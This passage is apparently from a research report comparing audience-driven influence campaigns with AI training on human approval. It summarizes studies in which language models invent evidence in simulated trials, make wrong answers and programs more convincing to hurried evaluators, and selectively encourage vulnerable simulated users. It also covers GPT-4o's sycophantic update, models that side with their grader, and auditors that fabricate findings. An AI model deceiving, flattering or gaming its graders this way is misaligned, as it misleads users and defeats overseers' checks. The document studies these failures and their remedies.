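A prosecutor might invent evidence knowingly or might lose track of what is on the evidence list. To distinguish deception from hallucination, Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each of three training stages and asked models from all three stages whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked once with only the case and the evidence in view, and once in the middle of the trial, as a question the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the record.

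Inventions from late in training, such as surveillance video in an Old Bailey trial, were predictably easier to recognize. But models became worse at recognizing the same set of inventions as they received more training. They also made more mistakes in the middle of the trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination, meaning the model did not notice that it had made something up.

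A false "yes" given mid-trial could be another lie, because a prosecutor who has just used a claim, or is about to, has a reason to defend it. Asking outside the trial is a better test of what the model can recognize, though it doesn't reveal what the model was doing when it wrote the claim. In either case, an investigator who asked such a model whether its statements were true would learn less as training went on.

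### What reduced the fabrication

Instructions alone had little effect. When Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of all the permitted and forbidden strategies, its use of forbidden ones fell by 6 percent in the smaller model and 14 percent in the larger. Training first on examples of honest persuasion reduced their use more, by 16 to 45 percent, but most of the improvement disappeared once the models were again trained to change beliefs. Some models correctly listed the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning and then used them. El and Zou's instructions to stay faithful to the source had a similar weakness, because the audience's votes determined what the model learned.

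Teaching the models to recognize fabrication didn't help much either. After extra training, they identified invented claims almost perfectly but still used about as many illegitimate strategies as before.

Changing the reward had a much larger effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each illegitimate strategy that the auditor found. After 200 steps, the number of these strategies per game had fallen by 57 percent in the smaller model and 55 percent in the larger. When training started from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, the reductions were 72 and 61 percent. The penalty also made the models less persuasive. With the penalty alone, the change in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training, compared with 76 percent in the smaller model and 132 percent in the larger when there was no penalty and the instructions were simpler. The honest examples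 recovered some of the difference, especially in the larger model.

A penalty of 0.3 is severe, because a prosecutor can gain at most 0.9 by completely changing the skeptical juror's mind. But the penalty applies only once for each kind of strategy, so inventing six witnesses is penalized no more than inventing one. This may be one reason distortion of the facts fell less than pressure on the juror did. Penalizing every false claim would fix this, although the auditor would then have to find them all.

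The prosecutor could also have learned to fool the auditor, which was the same model that played the juror. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, some of them from models trained with the penalty. This is some reassurance, but the sample was small and the reviewers saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own. The method also needs a list of what is true, which can be drawn from a court case but usually not from a political argument.

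A propagandist has no reason to impose such a penalty. Companies that sell model training can refuse the work. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches, but accepted the sales pitches and social media posts.

### Real people and a flood of facts

The most important check on these simulations is a set of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

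They also used the results to optimize some of the models for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 points for commercial ones, possibly because a commercial model's possible replies were more alike. Training a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. This fits the earlier argument that the best performers in a noisy test owe part of their success to luck, which an imitator can't copy.

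The researchers also gave the models different instructions, and the most effective told them to provide facts and evidence. Models with this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Conversations averaged nine minutes, so a participant might have faced a new claim about every 20 seconds.

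Hackenburg and colleagues used AI and professional fact-checkers to evaluate 466,769 claims. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This is the best evidence that the problem extends beyond simulated audiences, because the study measured changes in real people's opinions as well as accuracy. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original persuasive effect remained.

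Accuracy could fall even if false claims persuade people no better than true ones. A model that has to produce 25 facts about a local planning dispute may run out of good ones after ten. If participants were responding to the amount of apparent evidence, the remaining claims would add to persuasion whether or not they were true. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of its 2.3 points, so it must have favored something else as well.

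### When false claims pay

These experiments differ in whether anybody could catch a false claim before the score came in.

| Study | Whose reactions counted | Could anyone catch a false claim in time? | Effect on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | Upworthy's visitors | No, they had to click to find out | Unknown |
| Jiang and colleagues | Facebook users | Perhaps the advertiser, who approved each text | Unknown |
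| Pan and colleagues | Language models | Not by design | Unknown, though toxicity rose |
| *RLNVR* | Bluesky users, through their reactions to older posts | No, nobody saw the new posts | Unknown |
| El and Zou | Simulated people | No, they didn't see the sources | Usually worse, sometimes better |
| Wei and colleagues, without the penalty | Simulated juror | No, the juror's instructions ruled it out | Much worse |
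| Wei and colleagues, with the penalty | Simulated juror and an auditor | Yes, the auditor had the evidence | Better |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British adults | In principle, but they had little time | Worse |

Only Wei and colleagues varied the penalty for false claims, and truthfulness improved when they raised it. Together with the result for Llama's social media posts, this is strong evidence that optimizing for an audience doesn't always make content less truthful. Content becomes less truthful when the score rewards false claims, either directly or by rewarding something that leads to them, such as a large number of facts, and no penalty offsets the gain.

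How many readers have to check a false claim to remove its advantage depends on how much the claim gains when unchecked and loses when checked. Suppose an invented detail raises the share of readers who choose a product from 50 to 60 percent if they don't check it, but lowers it to 10 percent if they do. If a tenth of readers check, 55 percent still choose the product, and training on those choices will favor the false version. The advantage disappears only when a fifth of readers check.

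Checking must also happen before the score is final. A post's statistics settle within about 36 hours, so a correction published the following week doesn't change them. A shop with a reputation to protect may still lose customers later, and if its software learns from repeat purchases, those losses will eventually affect the model. An influence operation can abandon a discredited account and open another under a new name. Its feedback then includes the early reactions to a false story but little of the damage after people find out it was false.

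## What happens when models are trained on the approval of raters and users?

A rater with three minutes to judge an answer is much like someone who reads a false story before anyone has corrected it, because both react before they can find out what is true. But the rater is trying to pick the correct answer, and the laboratory paying for the rating wants that too. If training on ratings still makes a model more misleading, then optimization can exploit weaknesses in human judgment even when nobody intends it to.

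### Evaluators with three minutes, or ten

Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on two tasks whose right answers they already knew. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and each problem had 34 tests on average. The models had 7 billion parameters, a modest size even for the time.

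The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people who judged similar arguments with no time limit. The other had learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two chatbots. For programming, the reward came from a crude check of whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

People then evaluated the models' answers and programs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and had already dismissed careless candidates.

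| | Reading, reward from untimed judgments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

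The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model failing on different questions. In one case evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The scoring may account for part of that, because an answer of "unsure" counted as rejecting the output.

If half of a model's answers are correct and evaluators approve 70 percent of the correct ones, the error rates in the middle column imply that about 60 percent of approved answers would be correct before training and 50 percent after. Since half of all answers are correct anyway, approval after training would not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

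Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained. Laziness doesn't explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on ten people, and the rise in their error rates only just met the usual standard for statistical significance.

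### How wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other. After training, its arguments were coherent and its evidence seemed to fit. In an answer about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also quoted real passages selectively, which misled even people who checked the source.

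The programmers usually looked first for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and then ran a few simple tests. The trained model made fewer of those mistakes, and its incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests a programmer wrote. These programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which made them harder to read, so the programmers had to rely more on testing. One such program passed every test the programmer wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the programmer's first test.

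These were sensible ways to check a program in ten minutes, and they worked on the untrained model because its mistakes tended to be visible. Training removed the visible signs of mistakes much faster than the mistakes themselves.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary training. People evaluating the reading answers often chose "unsure", since training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well. People evaluating the programs became more confident, and their confidence became more accurate. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the harm. But laboratories have little need for raters when they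 can check every answer automatically.

Some of the effect may depend on the setup. Raters had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read, and raters with more time might resist persuasion better. The programming reward also imitated the evaluators' habit of running simple tests, so a model that learned to pass simple tests was bound to do well with them. The reading results are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because one of the reward models was trained on judgments from people with no time limit.

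Later research suggests that laboratories can do better when they have a more reliable measure than a hurried opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours to work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults that public benchmarks already measure so that no fallible person had to decide whether a fix had worked, but this only helps if the benchmark detects the fault.

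### A model that learns whom to exploit

Benchmarks missed most of the harm in a study Williams and colleagues published the same year as Wen's. The researchers trained a model on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from simulated users instead of feedback from paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model, then trained it toward the ones users liked and away from the ones users disliked.

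In the four kinds of conversation, users described a harmful urge to a chatbot acting as a therapist, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something risky, or asked about politics. When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged the harmful urges and agreed with political views, however extreme. In the booking conversations, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

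Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded sound advice and as few as 2 percent rewarded encouragement of the habit. The model learned to recognize those few from descriptions of the users and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

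A calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose sound advice earns an average reward of 0.7 from most users and 0.4 from the vulnerable 2 percent, while encouragement earns 0.1 from most users and 0.9 from the vulnerable group.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.694 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 0.704 |

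Singling out the vulnerable users raises the average by just 0.01, which a developer watching the average would probably overlook. But in conversations with those users, encouragement scores more than twice as high as sound advice. If the model can tell the groups apart, training on the other 98 percent of conversations does little to discourage this behavior. A reviewer reading a sample could also miss the problem, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36 percent chance of including no vulnerable users.

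Campaigns that target people do something similar on purpose. The Date Bait romance scammers, for instance, concentrated on the people who responded. Similarly, when a political operation tailors its messages to each community, it can look harmless to someone who sees only the messages sent to one of them. Nobody told the chatbot to look for gullible people, though. It also had more information than most propagandists do, since people reveal far more by talking to a chatbot than by liking a post.

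Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder for a model to target individually, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only what works on raters on average.

### Safeguards that made the problem harder to see

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback, and when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained and untrained models scored similarly.

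The researchers also had another AI model screen out conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. Screening often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings because of the screening, but it learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, which is harder to recognize as a fault. In the therapy and political conversations, the screening model caught most of the bad examples, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones it missed.

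Filtering training data can fail to remove an unwanted habit even when no user feedback is involved. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models that learn by imitating example answers. For two unwanted habits, deleting a small set of prompts did not remove the habit, but keeping those prompts and having a different model rewrite the answers did. The remaining examples were evidently enough to teach the habit.

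When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find reasons for what they already want to do. An auditor who asked the model to explain its advice would therefore usually get a reassuring answer.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would reward bad advice. The results therefore show what training does if some users are exploitable and the model can recognize them, but not how many such users exist. The researchers also call their setup for risky decisions unrealistic. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same kinds of behavior.

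More recently, Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, produced selective agreement in a newer model. They simulated users who asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as whether new streetlights were there to spy on them. A summary of earlier conversations showed whether the user trusted AI or was skeptical of it. The reward was higher for agreeing with trusting users and for giving skeptical users sensible answers. One sample answer to a trusting user praised the user's intuition and cited a study with a precise percentage, much like the convincing evidence in the reading task.

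The researchers compared reinforcement learning with a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. After reinforcement learning, the model rarely mentioned in its reasoning why it agreed with some users and not others. The rewritten instructions usually described the strategy openly, and deleting those passages reduced the bad behavior. The rewriting method seldom found such strategies unprompted, so in most runs the researchers told the model that rewrote the instructions to look for them.

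The experiment provides no evidence about how real users judge answers, because its reward was designed to favor agreement. It is relevant, though, to what investigators could learn about a campaign. If an operator's agents improve by rewriting their own instructions, those instructions may record what the agents have learned about their audience, whereas a retrained model's weights would be much harder to interpret.

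### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

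OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2 said that the reward for users' clicks was introduced along with changes involving memory and more recent data, and that each change had seemed helpful when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

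A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can make training favor flattery it used to discourage. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points lower than a plain one, while users' clicks score it 1 point higher. If clicks make up a quarter of the total reward, the flattering answer scores about 0.13 points lower overall. If they make up half, it scores 0.25 points higher. Training favors flattery once clicks make up more than a third of the reward.

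Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had specialists try the model, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of the specialists felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it gave more weight to the users' response than to a few specialists' subjective impressions.

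The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Training had already pushed the model toward getting better ratings from those clicks, so the test partly measured the same thing again. A larger test wouldn't have fixed this, because it would only have shown more precisely that people liked the update.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

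All of this comes from OpenAI, which called its account an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the different changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. The episode also caused wider concern about people who rely on chatbots when they are vulnerable. A New York Times article about users whom chatbot conversations had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. Such reports suggest that some real users resemble the vulnerable minority in the simulations, but not that GPT-4o had learned to single them out.

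### Competing for the public's votes

Chatbot Arena, whose votes supplied one of the rewards in the reading experiment, is also a leaderboard that companies use to advertise their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one, and the votes determine each model's score. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a famous brand, but developers can still tune a model to the topics and formats that Arena voters like.

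*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found a simpler way scores could mislead. In April 2025 the Arena allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of contests.

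The researchers also submitted several private versions to the real Arena and found that choosing the best one could improve a ranking even when the models were identical, in which case the whole gain is luck. By the earlier formula for the best of several noisy scores, choosing the best of ten versions would add 100 points if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65. An influence firm that shows its client only the best of ten posts exaggerates its skill in the same way.

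Training a model on votes can exploit flaws in the voters' judgment, whereas picking a lucky score doesn't, because each voter may have judged perfectly well. Wen and colleagues note that such votes often come from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on a comparison. When the researchers trained a model on Arena votes, evaluators accepted 70 percent of its wrong answers.

### From pleasing the judge to thinking about the judge

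These models didn't need to know that they were being scored. A newer concern is that a model may work out what its grader rewards and act on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. For example, a model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers cheating on a programming test but solves the problem properly because it expects the grader to catch it. That reason for behaving well no longer applies when there is no grader.

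In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. If a model is guided only by what its developers want, the grader's supposed preference shouldn't affect its behavior.

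The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run for capabilities with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 other programming evaluations, later versions of the model also sided with the grader more often on matters of style, though the trend varied between evaluations. The model's behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts between users and developers that didn't involve the grader. Training another model specifically to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

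The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find it in a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 differs in many ways from the model in the earlier experiment, so the different results could be due to the amount of training, the kind of tasks or something else.

These graders were automated, so the experiments don't show that a model would study a human rater's weaknesses similarly. The closest parallel in influence operations is an employee writing reports for a superior, rather than a propagandist writing for the public. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports the same kind of behavior in models trained to investigate other models for hidden faults. When each investigation was scored separately, the auditors learned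 to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established. Dark Clark's operators similarly took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The auditors did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model.

### Why some habits spread without earning anything

Training can also make a habit more common because it tends to accompany something else that the reward favors. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 50 of them in a confident tone, and 30 of the confident answers and 20 of the others are correct. If training keeps only the correct answers, 60 percent of those kept will be confident, even though the grader ignored tone and made no mistakes.

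*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. The paper extends the covariance formula for sycophancy to any trait that someone can score. In a small artificial system where the researchers could calculate everything exactly, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, as the equation predicted.

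Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) provides a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread, and tests it in several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. The habit of working out what any grader wants earns reward in every type of task, while a trick that fools one grader earns it in only one.

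The same reasoning could apply to an influence-for-hire firm, which can learn a single client's tastes but, with twenty clients, may do better by learning what makes clients renew their contracts. In either loop, a fault that grows under optimization isn't necessarily evidence of a weakness in the people who gave the feedback. Establishing that requires checking whether they would reward the fault by itself.

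### Shared and unshared weaknesses

The table includes only human weaknesses, not errors in counting or in a reward model. An entry for campaigns means that campaigns benefit from the weakness, not necessarily that their metrics led them to it.

| Weakness | In training on approval | In campaigns and on social media |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in both** | | |
| People react before they can check | Evaluators accepted invented evidence | People repeated invented stories about Zelenskyy's purchases |
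| People reward agreement | Users' clicks probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic | Users like and repost posts that match their values |
| First reactions differ from considered judgment | An A/B test favored an update that OpenAI soon withdrew | Twitter's software favored angry political tweets that users rated lower |
| Some people are much easier to exploit | Shown only with simulated users | Romance scammers concentrate on people who respond |
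| **Found only in training** | | |
| Careful checks become predictable | Wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests | No documented case |
| Complexity hides mistakes | Wrong programs became harder to read | No documented case |
| **Found only in campaigns** | | |
| People spread what they dislike or don't believe | A thumbs-down counts against an answer | An angry reply counts as engagement |
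| People may treat popularity as evidence | Raters don't see one another's votes | Fake likes and views can make a fringe opinion look common, though their effect on belief is unmeasured |

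## Can the feedback be repaired, or only the pressure on it reduced?

An AI laboratory whose raters approve invented evidence can collect a different kind of rating, give the raters more help, train the model less heavily on their ratings, or limit what it learns about the raters. Platforms have similar options because they control the engagement counts, ranking software and accounts that an influence operation depends on. But the operator is the one using this feedback to optimize content, so a more accurate measure could help the operator too.

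### Asking for the rating later

The most direct repair is to reward the real goal. Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when training rewarded correctness itself, but most questions have no answer key. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to the real goal with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows people a simulated outcome before they rate advice. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess.

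Liang and colleagues' main test used a shopping chatbot that could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer needed one particular feature and had to ask the chatbot about it. They scored a customer who bought nothing at 0 and one who bought an unsuitable product at −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 1,000 euros for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost 800 scored 0.8.

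A large language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. When it rated the chatbot right after each conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real outcome got steadily worse. One chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the three televisions had it, when none did. When the model gave its ratings after seeing the simulated outcome, satisfaction and the real outcome improved together.

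Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

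The immediate ratings are nearly identical. Given how much individual ratings varied, an A/B test would need about 6,200 people per chatbot to detect a difference that small, and the worse chatbot would have the higher score. With ratings given after the outcome, about 25 people per chatbot would be enough to identify the better one.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate, because they don't depend on what the chatbot said and it can't raise its rating by distorting them. Suppose an honest answer gets a rating of 3, while a lie gets 5 if the customer never finds out and 1 if the customer does. With immediate ratings, lying gets the higher rating. If the simulation exposes the lie 70 percent of the time, lying gets 2.2 on average, which is lower than the 3 for honesty. Lying would get a higher average than honesty only if the simulation missed more than half of the lies.

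People tested these chatbots but didn't supply the ratings used to train them. A television's resolution is also easy to check, while career advice may take years to prove good or bad. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

An honest publisher could borrow the idea by asking subscribers a month later which articles had been worth reading. This approach would do little to stop a propagandist, who can abandon an account before the consequences arrive. Platforms can impose some consequences themselves. Schroeder and colleagues propose denying revenue to content from malicious swarms, though this would hurt spammers more than governments.

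### Ranking posts by agreement

Platforms can also rank posts on something other than engagement. They can ask users what they want to see, but in Milli and colleagues' experiment this mainly removed posts from the other side. They can also favor posts that people on opposing sides both like, which researchers call bridging. For example, if two parties have equal numbers of supporters, a post liked by 60 percent of one party's supporters and 2 percent of the other's gets more likes than a post liked by 25 and 20 percent. Ranking each post by its share of likes in the party that likes it less puts the second post far ahead, at 20 percent to 2.

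*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings, chosen or designed to improve relations between groups, on 9,386 people during the 2024 US presidential election. For six months, a browser extension reordered posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for some participants and left the platforms' own ranking in place for others. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. If you picked at random one person with an alternative ranking and one with the platforms' own, the first would be less hostile about 51 percent of the time.

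The change had little effect on how long people used the platforms. Participants spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported more bad experiences on social media, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the study, compares the result with two earlier experiments. The study's rankings narrowed the gap in feelings toward the parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The earlier experiments found reductions of 2.1 points on X and 0.96 points on Facebook. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, and the extension did reach only people on desktop computers. But the people writing the posts had no reason to adapt to a few thousand altered feeds. If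 a whole platform changed its ranking, publishers and propagandists would start optimizing for the new score.

Fake accounts could corrupt the score too, since accounts for hire aren't tied to one side. NATO StratCom COE found that the accounts it purchased had also reposted criticism of the Biden administration on X and followed accounts critical of Donald Trump on Bluesky.

A laboratory could apply the same principle by rewarding only answers that raters with opposing views both like. That should reduce political flattery. It wouldn't help with errors that raters make regardless of their views, such as accepting invented evidence when they have too little time to check it.

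### Helping people judge

Giving evaluators more time may not be enough to repair the feedback. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on feedback from people who had no time limit, and the language model trained with it still became more misleading. Evaluators may also need someone to point out what they have missed.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate between AI models helps judges choose the right answer. Two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind,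 2024) used weaker AI models as judges. These judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had information they lacked, but the results were mixed when the debaters didn't.

Debate is a promising way to catch invented evidence, because an opponent who has the source can expose it. The prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' simulated trials had no such opponent, and adding a penalty from an auditor who could see the evidence reduced the fabrication. Debate is less promising for difficult reasoning, because the judge may be unable to tell which debater is right.

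An AI critic, which looks for faults in a single answer, takes fewer resources than a debate. OpenAI researchers reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also from 2024, that their critics found more errors in code than paid reviewers did. The critics also invented errors, though less often when a person worked with them. With Rosu and Wang's auditors, findings were rewarded just for being alarming, and a laboratory that trains critics has to avoid doing the same.

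Some people targeted by fraud now have a similar assistant. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes Sago, a free chatbot run by a company called Mythos Labs. People can forward a suspicious job offer or message to Sago, which assesses whether it is likely to be a scam and explains the risks. It works in more than 40 languages and has been available in Southeast Asia since December 2025. Meta says many people use it again, but gives no figures for how often its verdicts are right or how much money it has saved anyone. Sago also helps only people who are already suspicious enough to ask.

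Warnings given in advance, known as inoculation or prebunking, can reach people who wouldn't ask for them. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube ads. On a test question asked within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points more likely than other users to recognize a technique. Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit of a game with the same purpose could last three months if researchers kept testing the players, but faded within about two months if they didn't. The tests probably served as reminders.

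Even a small improvement in readers' judgment can reduce how strongly an optimizer favors false content. In the earlier example of an invented product detail, 55 percent of readers chose the false version when a tenth of them checked it, compared with 50 percent for the honest version. If a warning raised the share who check by 5 points, 52.5 percent would choose the false version. This would halve its advantage, but training would still favor it. Recognizing a technique in a test is easier than checking a claim while scrolling, so the real reduction might be smaller.

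Schroeder and colleagues support prebunking and propose labeling posts that probably come from a swarm and letting users hide them. They warn that a swarm could try to corrupt the labels by reporting its opponents and vouching for its own posts. They are more cautious about AI agents that openly argue against a campaign, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent.

### Optimizing less

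A laboratory can keep the same ratings and stop training earlier. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to picking the best of many answers shows how precise the timing has to be. If training stops at x times the ideal distance from the starting model, then

share of the best possible gain = x × (2 − x).

Stopping 20 percent too early or too late loses only 4 percent of the gain, and stopping 50 percent too early or too late loses 25 percent. A rough estimate of when to stop is good enough, but to make one the laboratory still needs some measure it trusts more than the reward, such as a few hundred answers that experts have checked carefully. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let honesty problems block a release also depends on having such a measure.

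The KL penalty doesn't need a second measure, but it restrains some faults much better than others. It barely restrains flattery, because most starting models already flatter people sometimes. Raising the share of flattering answers from 50 to 90 percent adds only about 0.37 to the KL divergence, roughly a tenth of what picking the best of 100 answers adds. A penalty strict enough to prevent this increase would also prevent many useful changes.

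### Removing accounts

Platforms can quickly reduce the pressure by removing accounts, which leaves an operator with fewer posts to try and fewer people to try them on. In October 2026, more than 50 invented personas began posting on X about elections in the United States, Israel and France, and over 1,000 other accounts spread their posts. The security company Alethea attributed the accounts to the Social Design Agency's Doppelganger campaign. According to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), they produced an estimated 150,000 reposts in three days, but only about 38,000 were still visible by October 10 because X had suspended so many of the accounts. The posts drew little authentic engagement.

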